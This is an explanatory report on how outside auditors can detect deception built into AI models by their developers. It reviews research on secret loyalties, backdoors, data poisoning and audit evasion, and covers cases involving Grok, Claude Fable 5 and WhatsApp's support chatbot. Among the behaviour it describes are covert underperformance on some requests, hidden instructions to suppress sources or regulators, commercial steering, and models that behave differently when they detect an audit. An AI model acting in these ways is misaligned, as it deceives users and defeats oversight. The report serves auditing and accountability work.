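# Detecting deception built into an AI model by its own developer

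## What counts as deception by the developer, and where it can be built in

A large language model is a program that writes text in reply to text. The company that makes it, the developer, trains it on an enormous body of writing, trains it further to behave as a helpful assistant, and offers it to the public through an app or an API, an interface that other programs can call. Many of the developer's choices shape the model's answers, such as which data to use, which replies to reward, and what standing instructions to attach to every question. Most of these choices are ordinary product design, but some could work against the person asking, who sees only the finished answer and has little to compare it with.

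Developer-intended deception is behaviour that the developer chose and conceals from users, and that misleads them about something they would want to know. Outside auditors, such as journalists, academics, regulators and business customers, look for it without the developer's help or consent. They usually have only black-box access, which lets them send inputs and read outputs. White-box access also lets an auditor inspect or modify the weights (the trained numbers that make up the model) and the activations (the intermediate values it computes on the way to an answer). Anyone can download the weights of an open-weight model, so every outsider has white-box access to it. The developers of the leading commercial models keep white-box access to themselves.

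### Chosen, material and concealed

American consumer law offers the most developed test for the second and third parts of the definition. In its *Policy Statement on Deception* (1983), the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) treats a representation, omission or practice as deceptive if it is likely to mislead a consumer acting reasonably and is material, meaning likely to affect what the consumer chooses or does. The test does not require that anyone was actually misled. It does not require intent either, although the FTC infers materiality when a seller meant to convey the misleading claim.

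For language models, the definition of deception must again include the developer's choice, because these models often mislead people without anyone having decided that they should. *Unknown Unknowns* (Srivastav, Pape and Schönherr, 2026) describes ten categories of "hidden intentions", including commercial manipulation and strategic vagueness. The researchers wrote five prompts per category that were likely to bring out the behaviour, put each prompt to three publicly available models, and had three annotators judge the answers. Every model produced at least one offending answer. A small DeepSeek model, asked to choose between two makes of car, wrote of "Cheapskate Chevrolet". The researchers set out to show that such behaviour exists and did not measure how often it occurs. They also note that it can arise by accident when training rewards answers that people like. A single answer like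 the Chevrolet one is therefore very weak evidence that the developer chose to mislead, for example through an arrangement with the rival carmaker.

Recent American policy does consider whether the developer chose the behaviour. In a policy statement open for comment until 31 July 2026, the FTC proposed to treat a company as likely to deceive if it steers its system's outputs towards objectives that users do not expect, without adequate disclaimers. Reed Smith's *FTC proposes policy prohibiting deceptive steering of AI products and services* quotes the passage. Technical errors and hallucinations (confident inventions) would not automatically count, according to Board Stewardship's *FTC Proposes AI Accuracy Policy Under Consumer Protection Law*, but deliberate undisclosed changes to factual output could. Arnold & Porter's *FTC's Proposed Policy Statement on AI Accuracy* (2026) traces the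 proposal to a presidential order that told the FTC to address state laws requiring companies to alter "truthful outputs". A rule for federal purchasing is closer still to the three-part definition, because it covers both choice and concealment, though only for partisan or ideological judgments. Vought (2025), in the White House budget office memorandum *Increasing Public Trust in Artificial Intelligence Through Unbiased AI Principles*, repeats an order that developers shall not "intentionally encode partisan or ideological judgments" unless the user prompted them or can readily see them.

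Three borderline cases show where the edges lie.

Many products run on a confidential system prompt, which is a set of instructions that the developer places before the user's message and the user normally cannot see. Suppose the prompt tells the model to keep answers short and prefer metric units. The developer chose these instructions and hides them, but no user would pick a different product on learning of them, so the omission is not material and does not count as deception. The FTC makes the same allowance: "Not all omissions are deceptive, even if providing the information would benefit consumers." Hiding the prompt would count as deception if it also told the model to play down complaints about the developer's other products.

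A developer may also disclose a practice only deep in a technical document, on page 140 for example. The 1983 statement warns that fine print may not correct a misleading impression, since reasonable people often read only the headline. Under the 2026 proposal, a disclosure must be more prominent the further the practice departs from what users would assume, according to Frankfurt Kurnit's *FTC seeks comment on AI accuracy policy statement*. The firm also notes that the proposal creates no new legal duties by itself. On this view, the behaviour still counts as concealed from the person who receives the altered answer, because a buried sentence does not reach them. An auditor should still cite the sentence, both in fairness to the developer and because it nearly settles whether the developer chose the behaviour.

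An announced refusal is not deception, because a user who reads "I can't help with that" knows to look elsewhere. Srivastav and colleagues include over-cautious refusals, which they call "safetyism", among their hidden intentions, so their count covers more than the definition here. A refusal that gives a false reason is harder to classify. For instance, a model might claim to have no information on a subject when a filter has removed it. The developer has then disclosed the refusal but concealed its cause, and whether the cause is material depends on the subject.

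### Three forms

Concealment of sources means hiding where an answer comes from. For example, a developer might tell a model to follow a guide written by a landlords' association and not to mention it. A tenant who asks whether the landlord may keep a deposit then gets a reply that reads like a neutral summary of the law. The advice might be correct, but the tenant would have weighed it differently if they had known its source.

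Commercial steering means biasing answers towards a product, a sponsor or the developer itself without disclosing it. Suppose a parent asks for a quiet dishwasher and the assistant names three. It always starts with the brand that pays the developer, which it calls "barely audible", and gives decibel figures only for the other two. The answer can mislead even if every sentence in it is true. The FTC already has a policy on advertising disguised as something else, published in the Federal Register (2016) and based on the 1983 test.

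Hidden refusal means withholding help, or giving worse help, while appearing to answer normally. For example, a shop owner might ask for a program to move customer records from the developer's service to a competitor's. The developer does not want the model to help customers leave, so the model writes code that looks complete but fails on large files. The owner concludes that the job must be difficult. This is probably the hardest of the three forms to notice, because models also make such mistakes through ordinary incompetence.

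Any of these may serve the interests of a person, company or state, called the beneficiary (some papers write "principal"). If training has given the model a general tendency to advance one beneficiary's interests covertly, researchers call that tendency a secret loyalty.

### Where the behaviour can sit

A developer can build deception into the weights or into the serving layer, which is everything between the weights and the user. The choice matters to an auditor because each place leaves different traces.

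| Place | What the developer does there | Trace | Who can see it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training data and fine-tuning | Teaches the tendency through examples or rewards | Datasets, grading instructions, saved versions of the model, the weights | The developer; for open-weight models, anyone can see the weights |
| System prompt | Writes an instruction that precedes each conversation | The text and its revision history | The developer; users only if the model repeats it |
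| Retrieval and search | Selects or ranks the documents that the model reads before answering | Ranking rules, blocklists, query logs, any links under the answer | The developer; users see the links, and website owners may see the visits |
| Filters and routing | Checks questions or answers, then blocks them, rewrites them or passes them to another model | Filter rules, routing logs, shifts in speed or style | The developer; outsiders see only the shifts |
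| Steering during generation | Adjusts activations or word probabilities while the model writes | Code and settings in the serving software | The developer; a downloaded copy of the weights will not contain it |

Training a model to deceive can take little data. Banerjee and Aarne (2026), in *AI Integrity*, cite an experiment in which 250 malicious documents were enough to plant a hidden behaviour in models of 600 million to 13 billion parameters. They call an outsider's attempt to do this through public web data "spray and pray", because the outsider cannot know which documents will pass the developer's filters. Data for the later stages of training are mostly private, so tampering there requires an insider. A developer working on its own model controls the filters and already has access to the private data.

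The training data also need not look suspicious. Joe Kwon's *How Secret Loyalty Differs from Standard Backdoor Threats* describes an experiment called Phantom Transfer. Researchers prompted one model to love the United Kingdom, collected its short answers to general questions, and removed every overt reference to the country. Other models trained on the remaining answers, including models from a different family, still became pro-British. An AI judge that knew exactly how the attack worked could not filter out the samples responsible. An auditor who obtained such a dataset by court order might therefore read all of it and find nothing wrong. They would learn far more from a record of how the dataset was made.

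Cruder changes to the weights are detectable. Setting many of them to zero leaves the zeros behind, and adding random noise makes the model measurably worse than its saved earlier versions, as Banerjee and Aarne observe. But this comparison requires those earlier versions, which the developer holds. Banerjee and Aarne worry more about a model swap, in which an attacker trains a corrupted model separately and substitutes it for the real one. They propose using a checksum, a short fingerprint computed from the model file. A checksum protects users against a dishonest developer only if someone else keeps the reference fingerprint and can compute a new one from the model actually running.

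Deception is easier to build into the serving layer than into the weights, and easier to remove afterwards. Srivastav and colleagues produced all ten of their categories in two unmodified open-weight models, Mistral-7B and Llama3.2-3B, using only routing and role instructions. So a product can deceive even when there is nothing deceptive in its weights, and an auditor who examines only the weights could wrongly clear it. A developer can also withdraw a system prompt in minutes, whereas a tendency in the weights stays in every copy.

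The access to demand depends on where the deception is built in, and official and academic views differ. Vought's memorandum lets agencies ask vendors about training activities, system prompts, content filters and changes by resellers, but advises them to avoid compelling disclosure of weights where practicable. *Seamless Deception* (2026) reports a gap in the reliability of audits done through an API alone and calls for auditors to receive the weights of new models. Vendor documents are better evidence than weights for a prompt or a filter, if the vendor fills them in truthfully, but they may be worth very little for a trained tendency.

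### Not misalignment, and not quite a backdoor

Most research on deceptive models is about emergent misalignment in the broad sense, where training leads a model to pursue something nobody intended. This harms the developer too, so the developer has good reason to look hard for it. Much of the usual reasoning about detection no longer applies when the developer built the deception in deliberately.

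Unlike a training process, a developer can study its auditors. The essay *How do intentional secret loyalties differ from other schemer motivations?* points out that a person inserting a goal can learn which audits to expect and refine the model until it passes them. A developer is better placed to do this than any intruder because it can see the auditor's account and the run of nearly identical questions that reveals an audit, and it can serve honest answers to that account alone. Volkswagen did the equivalent with its diesel cars, whose software recognised an emissions test and cut pollution for its duration. Banerjee and Aarne list Volkswagen among their precedents for misconduct by company leadership, and note that senior executives can often override security controls and influence internal reviews.

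Developers also have less incentive to look for deception they built in themselves. Finding emergent misalignment lets a company avoid an accident, but finding its own commercial steering brings it no benefit and creates evidence for a future plaintiff. A clean internal safety report is therefore weak evidence that the developer built in no deception.

However, intentional deception leaves evidence that accidents do not. Somebody decided on it, somebody else carried it out, and there was a reason, most often money. Staff remember what happened, and some of them leave and may disclose it. The same essay adds that penalties can deter an intentional culprit, who has a reputation, capital and liberty to lose, but cannot deter an optimisation process. Its argument about traces, however, depends on the attacker being outside the training pipeline (the sequence of steps that produces the model)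 and having to cross a boundary that the defenders watch. A developer crosses no such boundary and owns the logs that investigators would need.

The essay also points out that a model could become loyal to its maker by accident, which makes it much harder to conclude that a developer built the loyalty in. Loyalty to one's maker is a simple idea for a model that knows who made it, and it is common in human writing. The essay suggests that something like this may explain why Grok, the model made by Elon Musk's company xAI, looked up Musk's views before answering. The more prominent the beneficiary is in the training data, the weaker the loyalty is as evidence of intent. The bias an auditor would suspect first, towards the developer or its chief executive, is therefore the easiest to explain as an accident, while a bias towards an obscure supplier would be hard to explain innocently.

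Backdoors are the other closely related problem. An attacker usually trains a backdoored model to behave normally until a trigger appears, such as a particular phrase, and then to do one specified thing. Kwon contrasts this with a secret loyalty, where the attacker specifies a goal and leaves the model to work out when and how to serve it. Neural Cleanse, a backdoor detection tool, computes how small a change to the input will push a model towards each possible output, and flags any output that needs a suspiciously small change. Tools like this may miss a secret loyalty because, without a fixed trigger, there may be no such output to find. Kwon expects a loyalty to need more training data than a backdoor, which would give data filters more to catch, but this helps little if the suspected developer runs the filters.

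Developer-intended deception can take either form, but often it will need neither. A company that wants a sponsor's dishwasher at the top of the list can use a line in the system prompt rather than a scheming model. The auditor has to discover the activation condition, the circumstances in which the behaviour appears, which might be a topic, a country or a type of customer. Banerjee and Aarne consider a consistent political bias straightforward to detect, because repeated questions on sensitive topics will reveal it. Behaviour that appears only under narrow conditions is much harder to detect. A hidden condition does not prove bad faith. Li and Kim (2026), in *Position: Retire the "Positive Backdoor" Label*, discuss models whose secret triggers serve protective purposes, such as releasing privileged knowledge only to someone with the right credential. They propose the neutral name "secret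 alignment" and would treat such mechanisms as insecure until rigorous testing supports them.

### The secret-loyalty literature and the defenders' advantages

Work on secret loyalties grew out of concern about coups. Banerjee's *Secretly Loyal AIs* (2025) drew on a report by the research group Forethought about how AI could help a small group seize power. In May 2026, Lamerton and Roger's *Narrow Secret Loyalty Dodges Black-Box Audits* presented the first test models with a narrow secret loyalty. Researchers deliberately give test models a known hidden behaviour so they can score audit methods. A position paper at ICML 2026, a leading machine-learning conference, then made the case for a research field. The paper, *AIs with Secret Loyalties are a Serious but Addressable Threat*, separates overt loyalties, such as directives in a published specification, from secret ones. Markets, governance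 and public scrutiny may deal with overt loyalties, but secret ones escape that scrutiny and so call for technical work. The paper's agenda has five directions: build more test models, try existing defences on them, find out which ways of installing a loyalty are practical, protect the monitoring systems themselves, and learn to detect and remove a loyalty after training. Few people are doing any of this so far, according to *Why Formation Research is working on secret loyalties*. Formation Research plans to pass its own results to AI companies and governments.

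The literature is less clear about cases where the company as a whole is responsible for the deception. Davidson's *ML research directions for preventing catastrophic data poisoning* (2026) lists outsiders, insiders and misaligned AI systems as attackers. Banerjee (2026), in *How much should we worry about secretly loyal AIs*, defines a secret loyalty as concealed from legitimate actors "including the AI developer", but worries most about states and the leadership of AI companies. This suggests a rogue executive in a company that would otherwise want to know about the loyalty. The position paper defines the loyalty as undisclosed to operators, auditors or users, which can include a loyalty the developer knows about.

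This matters for Banerjee's main argument, that secret loyalties are easier to defend against than misalignment. Banerjee gives five reasons and assumes that the defenders mostly work inside the company or for a government. Those reasons apply very differently when the company itself is the suspect.

Monitoring is the least effective defense when the developer is the attacker. Banerjee expects an attacker to have an automated AI researcher do the technical work, so defenders would only need to read the messages that humans send to it. But those messages are on the developer's servers, and an outside auditor will get them only from a court or a whistleblower.

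Banerjee also argues that defenders need to catch each culprit only once, because they can then dismiss, prosecute or lock out the person responsible. This does not apply when the culprit is the company itself, because it will train the next model too and may have learned from the exposure how it was caught. Fines and lost customers still deter companies, but they protect less well than removing the culprit.

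A further reason is that defenders can rehearse the attack. If they are as capable as the attacker and have as much computing power, they can install a loyalty themselves, study the signature it leaves and search for that signature elsewhere. Banerjee calls this a weak claim even in the original setting. An outside auditor has far less computing power and does not know the procedure, so can at best practise on open-weight models and hope the lessons carry over. A more useful corollary is that anyone who installs a hidden behaviour will usually want to know whether it worked, and so needs a way to measure it. Inside a company that probably means a test set, a results page or a report to a manager, and an investigator can ask for all of those by name.

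Comparing models from different companies works well for detecting a loyalty that one developer installed, because its rivals' models are unlikely to share it. An auditor with only black-box access can put the same questions to several models and look for one that answers differently. The method fails when rivals share the motive. For example, if every company saves money by quietly giving some users a cheaper model, comparing the companies won't reveal it. Banerjee adds that the method also fails if one company pulls so far ahead that it has no peer to be compared with, which Banerjee thinks is more likely than not.

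The list of possible beneficiaries is also still short when the developer is the suspect, and even gets shorter. Banerjee counts about 25 high-priority beneficiaries worldwide, and another 500 to 2,000 if one includes every insider with access to training. An auditor who already suspects one developer can begin with the company, its owners and executives, its products and its paying partners, many of whom appear in public filings. Testing each name still takes a lot of work, as Kwon warns, because favouritism has to show across many varied situations to be distinguished from noise. For the names at the top of the list, a positive result will not be enough to show that the developer built the favouritism in, because the model may have picked it up from the company's publicity in its training data.

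## How known cases came to light

Outsiders found four cases in 2025 and 2026 by reading material the company had left accessible: a system prompt, a log of searches, a technical document, and the code behind some web pages. They did not work through a list of possible beneficiaries. The cases fit the definition of developer-intended deception to different degrees, and one was probably an accident.

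### Grok 3: an instruction about search results

xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, released its Grok 3 chatbot in mid-February 2025, and Musk promoted it as "maximally truth-seeking". Within days it was embarrassing him. Users posted answers in which Grok called Musk the biggest spreader of misinformation, and others in which it put Donald Trump first among people who deserved the death penalty. xAI stopped the death-penalty answers by adding a line to the prompt, according to The Decoder's *xAI alters Grok chatbot to shield Elon Musk from misinformation claims* (2025).

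On 23 February a user of Musk's social network X, writing as Wyatt Walls, posted another line from the prompt: "Ignore all sources that mention Elon Musk/Donald Trump spread misinformation." Walls's post, which MacRumors (2025) reproduced, showed the line in the part of the prompt about search results. Extracting the line took no special skill. According to eWeek, a user asked Grok to "print out all instructions" it followed when working out who spreads the most disinformation on X, and Grok listed them. Models can invent such lists, but xAI soon confirmed that this line was real.

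Igor Babuschkin, an xAI cofounder and its head of engineering, gave the company's explanation on X, writing that an employee had changed the prompt "without asking anyone at the company for confirmation" (quoted in Nolan, 2025, *xAI chief engineer blames former OpenAI employee*). He added that the employee had come from OpenAI and had not yet absorbed xAI's culture, that Musk was not involved, and that xAI reversed the change as soon as people pointed it out. According to eWeek, he also said that the employee had seen negative posts on X and wanted to help, and that code reviewers missed the change. By 25 February Grok was naming Musk and Trump again, MacRumors reports. The line was therefore in Grok 3 for about a week at most, and probably for only a few days if the employee was reacting to posts about the new model.

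With this explanation, xAI conceded that the instruction existed and disputed only who chose it. VentureBeat quotes a former xAI engineer, Benjamin De Kraker, who asked whether people could really change Grok's system prompt without review, and another user who called the explanation damage control. Outsiders could not check the explanation because the record of who edited and approved the prompt was inside xAI.

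Babuschkin also offered the leak as proof of openness. He wrote that xAI does not protect its system prompts because users should be able to see what it asks Grok to do. The Independent's *Elon Musk’s Grok AI was specifically instructed not to say he spread* quotes the post at length. The Decoder objected that the same prompt contained an instruction never to display it. Babuschkin replied that this instruction only kept the prompt out of ordinary answers. That is plausible, since Grok did print the prompt when asked. But a user who asked only who spreads misinformation got an answer based on filtered sources, with no sign that they had been filtered.

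### Grok 4: searches for the owner's opinion

xAI released Grok 4 late on Wednesday 9 July 2025. It is a reasoning model, which means that it writes out intermediate steps before it answers, and the app lets users open those steps along with any searches. Users soon noticed that on contested questions Grok was looking up what Musk thought. This surprised some experts, according to The Star's *Elon Musk's latest Grok chatbot searches for billionaire mogul's views* (2025).

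Accounts differ on who first noticed Grok 4 consulting Elon Musk's views. MacRumors' *Grok 4 'Truth-Seeking' AI Consults Musk's Stance on Sensitive Topics* (2025) credits the data scientist Jeremy Howard, who showed that 54 of the 64 citations in an answer about Israel and Palestine concerned Musk's views. In *Grok*, the computer scientist Willison (2025) reports hearing about it from Howard but traces it back to another X user, @micah_erfan.

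Willison bought a month's subscription for $22.50 and reproduced the behaviour on his first attempt. He asked Grok which side it supported in the Israel-Palestine conflict and asked for a one-word answer. The displayed steps began with a remark that Grok has no personal opinions. Grok then searched the web for Musk's stance and searched X for Musk's own posts containing "Israel", "Palestine", "Gaza" or "Hamas". The searches returned 10 web pages and 19 posts, and Grok answered "Israel". In another user's session, quoted in Engadget's *Grok 4 reportedly checks Elon Musk's views before offering its opinion*, one step reads, "As Grok, built by xAI, alignment with Elon Musk's view is considered."

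Other tests narrowed down what triggered the behaviour. Journalists at TechCrunch saw similar searches on other contested subjects, including US immigration policy. A question about the best type of mango produced no search for Musk (The Decoder, *xAI says Grok 4 is no longer searching for Musk's views*, 2025). When Willison replaced "who do you support" with "who should one support", Grok ignored the one-word limit, ran five searches and wrote a long comparison of both sides. The original question did not always produce the same behaviour either. When another user asked it, Grok searched for its own past statements and then answered "Palestine".

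Willison checked the system prompt, the most obvious possible cause. Grok readily repeated both the prompt and the instructions for its search tool, and neither mentioned Musk. The prompt told Grok to look for sources representing all parties to a controversy. Willison's best guess was that Grok could identify xAI as its developer and Musk as xAI's owner, and so turned to Musk's views when asked for its opinion. He thought there was "a good chance this behavior is unintended".

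xAI gave much the same account. On 13 July its published prompt included a comment that this was not the policy it wanted for a truth-seeking AI and that "a fix to the underlying model is in the works", The Decoder reports. In a statement on 15 July, quoted by Willison (2025), the company explained that Grok reasoned that an AI has no opinions and then searched for what xAI or Musk had said "to align itself with the company". xAI added a line to the prompt requiring answers to come from Grok's independent analysis. The behaviour had been public for less than a week.

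If xAI was right that the model itself needed fixing, the tendency was in the weights and the new line only hid it. This is a weak case of deception by the developer. Someone who read only the word "Israel" could not tell where it came from, but the app showed the searches to anyone who opened them, and nobody produced evidence that xAI had trained Grok to make them. The evidence for an accident is also thin. xAI had published no system card, the technical document describing a model's training, testing and safeguards, so outsiders had little to check its account against.

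### Claude Fable 5: a policy stated in the system card

Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 in June 2026 and published a 319-page system card covering it and a related model, Mythos 5. Jonathon Ready drew attention to a passage near the beginning of the card, and on 10 June Willison (2026) quoted it at length in *If Claude Fable stops helping you, you'll never know*. Anthropic revised the card on 11 June, so quotations like Willison's preserve the original wording.

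The passage described new interventions that limited the model's effectiveness on requests "targeting frontier LLM development", meaning work on the most advanced language models. Examples included pipelines for the main stage of training, infrastructure for training across many machines, and the design of AI chips. Anthropic already had safeguards for cybersecurity, biology and chemistry, and distillation, which is training one model on another's answers. With those, Fable 5 handed the request to a weaker model, Opus 4.8, and told the user. With the new safeguards it would do neither, and they would "not be visible to the user". Anthropic estimated that they would affect about 0.03% of traffic, concentrated in fewer than 0.1% of organisations, which is too rare for casual spot checks to catch.

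The card listed three methods as examples, without committing Anthropic to any of them. Prompt modification changes the instructions or the request before the model reads them. Steering vectors are sets of numbers that the serving software adds to the model's activations while it writes, to push the answer in a chosen direction. Parameter-efficient fine-tuning trains a small number of weights, which a developer can keep as an add-on and apply to selected requests. All three can work from the serving layer without changing the main weights.

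The result was a hidden refusal. Anthropic's reasons for restricting this work were that recent models can speed up their own development and that it did not want to help other developers build equally risky systems without matching safeguards. Its terms of service already banned using Claude to build competing models, but that ban mainly restrains customers who respect it.

Anthropic explained the secrecy only after the protest, in a statement reproduced in Willison (2026), *Anthropic Walks Back Policy That Could Have ‘Sabotaged’ AI Researchers Using Claude*. "Visible safeguards can be probed," it wrote, so they have to be robust, and making them robust takes time. An attacker can send many variants of a forbidden request, see which ones the filter flags, and keep adjusting the wording until one gets through. The UK's AI Security Institute had published an automated attack of this kind that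 worked on Anthropic's filters. If the only sign of detection is slightly worse code, the attacker has little evidence of which requests were flagged. Anthropic added that it could target invisible safeguards more narrowly, which let it release the model quickly with very few false positives (innocent requests that the filter flags).

The argument about probing is sound, but the secrecy also harms honest users. A researcher who cannot see that a filter has caught an innocent request cannot report the mistake, and such reports had helped Anthropic improve its earlier filters. Outsiders also could not check the claim of very few false positives, or notice if the company later widened the filter. Much research on making models safe uses the same tools as building them, and some safety researchers held off using Fable 5 because they could not tell whether the filter covered their work. Critics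 also asked why Anthropic did not use silent safeguards against cyberattacks, where the danger seemed greater. Willison objected to the purpose as well as the method. He did not want a model that "silently corrupts its replies" to slow down research that might conflict with Anthropic's goals.

Anthropic backed down almost immediately. By 11 June it had announced that flagged requests would visibly fall back to Opus 4.8 and that the API would return a reason for each refusal. It apologised and told WIRED, "We made the wrong tradeoff." Willison welcomed the visibility but wanted Anthropic to drop the whole category of refusals. The visible filter caught many more harmless requests than before, a number Anthropic hoped to reduce.

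People disagreed about whether a policy that Anthropic had published could deceive anyone. In Anthropic's defence, it named the methods and estimated the scale, when it could have said nothing and had a good chance of going unnoticed. A company set on deceiving its customers would be unlikely to publish its policy, although it might do so if it expected an employee to leak it, which would do more damage.

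However, the post announcing the model did not mention the policy. Its list of areas covered by the filters included only the three with visible safeguards, and it promised that users would be informed whenever a fallback occurred. A customer who read the announcement and skipped the card would have concluded that Fable 5 never held back silently. The FTC described this problem with fine print in 1983. Even someone who had read the whole card knew only that Fable 5 sometimes gave weaker help, not whether it had done so with their own request. The critics have the stronger argument, because a user deciding whether to trust a piece of code needs to know whether the model held back when writing it. The card does establish that the developer chose the behaviour, which is usually the hardest part to prove.

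### WhatsApp: orders in the page source

WhatsApp, Meta's messaging service, has a support chatbot and a public help centre. On 8 October 2026, staff at Redact, which sells software for deleting personal data, noticed that the code of a help page contained text browsers never displayed. They then read all 545 pages linked from the help centre and saved a copy of each. Saltman (2026), in *WhatsApp's Hidden Notes Told AI Not to Recommend a Regulator*, counts 102 blocks of hidden text on 80 of those pages. Rijo (2026), in *WhatsApp help pages hid 102 AI orders, one barring regulator referrals*, reports that the text sat near an element called HelpContentGalaxyLLMInclude. "LLM" usually stands for large language model.

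Most of the blocks were harmless, but two were not. The harmless ones clarified words that people confuse, sent questions to the right page or described paid plans, and one barred the chatbot from suggesting that anyone enter a false age.

One piece of hidden text was on WhatsApp's page about deleting an account. Users can delete an account only from inside the app, on their main phone and with a working number, so someone who has lost the phone has to wait for WhatsApp to delete the account automatically. That takes 30 days if the account has been deactivated, and otherwise generally 120 days without use, or 365 in the United States. The hidden text repeated these periods, which were also visible on the page, and added: "Do not recommend contacting any Data Protection Authority, regulator, or supervisory authority." It also ruled out suggesting that WhatsApp could delete the account by hand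 or that the user could try another phone.

The other was on the page about reporting and blocking, and applied once a user mentioned lawyers, courts or legal action. From then on, the chatbot was not to cite WhatsApp's terms or privacy policy, or refer to data protection laws such as Europe's GDPR, "including when a user raises them directly". It had to direct people with legal questions to a qualified professional.

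WhatsApp told WIRED that these were instructions for its support chatbot and that a bug, since fixed, had made them appear in the pages. A spokesperson said the company wanted its chatbots to give the best advice about WhatsApp and "not to offer legal advice". That is a good reason for most of the second block, but it does not explain the first because, as Cornelißen (2026) argues in *WhatsApp-Bot sollte Aufsicht verschweigen*, telling someone that a regulator exists is not legal advice. WhatsApp's own privacy policy for Europe tells users that they may complain to the Irish Data Protection Commission or any other competent authority, a right the GDPR guarantees.

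Nobody has shown that the chatbot followed the instructions. The Hacker News' *WhatsApp Hid Instructions in Help Pages* (2026) points out that Redact read the instructions but not the chatbot's answers. A simple test would have been to message the chatbot several times as a user who has lost their phone, ask where to complain, and save the replies. Without such a test, there is good evidence that WhatsApp meant to withhold the information, but no evidence that any user went without it.

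It is also unclear how long the instructions were in use. Redact still found both blocks on the evening of 15 October, and by the early hours of 18 October all 102 were gone. According to Cornelißen, WhatsApp removed them after WIRED's enquiry. They had been online for at least a week and may have been there much longer. Their removal is little evidence that the chatbot changed, because the bug WhatsApp described was that the public could see the text. The company could fix that and still send the chatbot the same instructions by another path.

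### Comparing the routes of discovery

None of these discoveries required much money or access to the weights. The table compares what each method proved and how the company could have blocked it.

| Case | What outsiders read | Evidence that answers changed | Evidence that the company chose it | How the company could close the route |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 3 | The system prompt, printed on request | Grok named Musk and Trump again after xAI removed the line | xAI confirmed the line but blamed one employee | Stop the model from repeating its prompt |
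| Grok 4 | Displayed reasoning and searches | Several users recorded the searches | None; xAI called it an unwanted result | Hide the reasoning and searches |
| Claude Fable 5 | The system card | Anthropic's own description | The company's written policy | Leave the passage out |
| WhatsApp | The source code of help pages | None; Redact did not test the chatbot | WhatsApp confirmed that the instructions were its own | Keep the text out of public pages |

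The sources that best showed what a company had decided gave the least evidence of how users were affected. Anthropic's card and WhatsApp's hidden text recorded decisions, but neither included an altered answer. The Grok 4 logs showed the behaviour in detail but did not establish its cause. An auditor who has one kind of evidence should therefore look for the other immediately. Someone who finds an instruction should test whether the model follows it before the company learns of the discovery, because the company may then remove it, as xAI did within about a day of Walls's post.

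The original text can be removed just as fast, so the auditor needs copies, preferably some made by a third party. The Internet Archive, which stores dated copies of web pages, saved the account-deletion page with the hidden text on 9 October and without it on 18 October. Anyone can therefore check Redact's finding without relying on its screenshots, which a sceptic might doubt because Redact has a commercial interest in stories about data that people cannot delete.

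Companies can close some of these routes for legitimate reasons. eWeek reports that Musk has said xAI will not display some of Grok 3's reasoning because competitors could use it to train their own models. Hiding reasoning for this purpose would also hide searches like those in Grok 4, and an outsider could not tell whether the developer mainly wanted to stop competitors or to conceal the searches.

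Only the cases that leaked can be counted, and they are unlikely to be typical, so they cannot be used to estimate how common this kind of deception is or how long it usually lasts. In all four, the company left something that outsiders could read. Behaviour trained into the weights, with no revealing prompt or visible reasoning, would not have been discovered in any of these ways. The known cases were short-lived, but three of the four involved new models that thousands of curious people were trying out in their first days. A less conspicuous scheme in an older product could run for years without being discovered.

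A possible case can easily go uncounted for lack of evidence. On 13 April 2025, seven weeks after xAI withdrew the instruction about misinformation, The Decoder again asked Grok who spread the most misinformation on X. Grok 2 and Grok 3 answered that the largest source was hard to identify, and they gave the same answer when the question was rephrased. The Decoder took the consistency as a sign of deliberate modification, but it had only the answers as evidence, and new training or different search results could also have produced them. In February, when the same question and the same two men were involved, a single printed line of the instruction had led xAI to admit the change within a day.

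## Testing a specific suspicion through the public interface

When The Decoder questioned Grok in April 2025, it got a series of similar answers but had nothing to compare them with. To test a suspicion, an auditor has to estimate what the model would have answered without the suspected influence and how much its answers normally vary. An outsider cannot switch the influence off, but can change one detail of a question and keep the rest the same, or ask the same question of a model whose developer has no stake in the answer.

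### A claim that can fail

Suppose an auditor suspects that a shopping assistant favours dishwashers from Brand A, whose manufacturer pays the developer. "The assistant favours Brand A" is too vague to disprove, because someone can always find an answer that flatters the brand. A testable version specifies the question, the outcome and the size of the effect. For example, the auditor could predict that when a user describes five comparable dishwashers and asks which to buy, the assistant will pick a given machine ten percentage points more often if it carries Brand A's name than if it carries Brand B's. Brand B should be about as well known as Brand A and have no known tie to the developer.

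The auditor then writes the prompts in matched pairs. Both prompts in a pair list the same five machines, with the same prices and noise levels, and differ only in one brand name. The auditor shuffles the list and moves the changing name from machine to machine, so it does not always belong to the quietest one. If names have no effect, the model should pick the machine with the changing name 20% of the time in both versions.

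Each pair of prompts needs several wordings. *Value Leakage* (2026) reports a test in which six models estimated the probability that large language models would lead to artificial general intelligence by 2035. The prompts differed only in the company tagged in a post. Some models gave a higher probability when the post tagged their own maker, while Gemini 3.1 Pro went about 3.9% lower when it tagged Google. Claude Opus 4.6 favoured its maker slightly, but almost entirely under one of the three wordings. An auditor who used only that wording would have overestimated the effect.

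Listing the dishwashers in the prompt lets the auditor control which ones the assistant considers, but it bypasses the assistant's own search, which a developer could also bias. A second set of prompts should therefore ask for a quiet dishwasher without naming any. These prompts have no brand name to swap, so the auditor needs a baseline from other models, ideally several, whose developers have no tie to Brand A. Those models should have search switched on if the suspected assistant uses it.

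### Fixing the scoring and spreading the questions

The auditor should decide how to score the answers before collecting any. For example, the auditor might count the one machine that each answer recommends, and count a refusal or a tie as no recommendation. Without a rule set in advance, the auditor may be tempted to settle doubtful answers in favour of the suspicion. Registering the plan with an independent archive proves that it was written before the answers were collected, and the auditor can keep it private until publication so that the developer does not read it.

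Auditors often use another language model as the judge, and the choice of judge can change the measured rate more than the effect they are looking for does. Maier, Sopa and colleagues (2026), in *Just Ask for a Table*, had three judge models score the same 1,000 replies from a test of sponsored flights. The judges counted 47%, 65% and 71% of the replies as recommending the sponsor. An earlier version of the program gave the judge too little room to finish its reasoning, so it returned blanks and the measured rate was 4.7%. Differences between groups were more consistent across judges than absolute rates were. When the researchers compared ways of resisting the sponsor, the average rates under the three judges stayed within 4.8 points of each other. An auditor should use the same judge for both groups, check a sample by hand, and be wary of any claim that rests on a single percentage.

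The questions should go through the product that people use. Wang, Baumann and colleagues (2026), in *API Benchmark Scores Do Not Reliably Transfer to Chatbot Interfaces*, sent identical prompts to the apps and APIs of ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini. Accuracy was 3.4 percentage points higher through the API on average, and repeated answers agreed more often. Adding publicly circulated system prompts to the API requests did not reliably close the gap. The researchers could match each app only to the closest documented API model, so part of the gap may reflect different models. Either way, an auditor who finds no deception through the API cannot conclude that the app is free of it.

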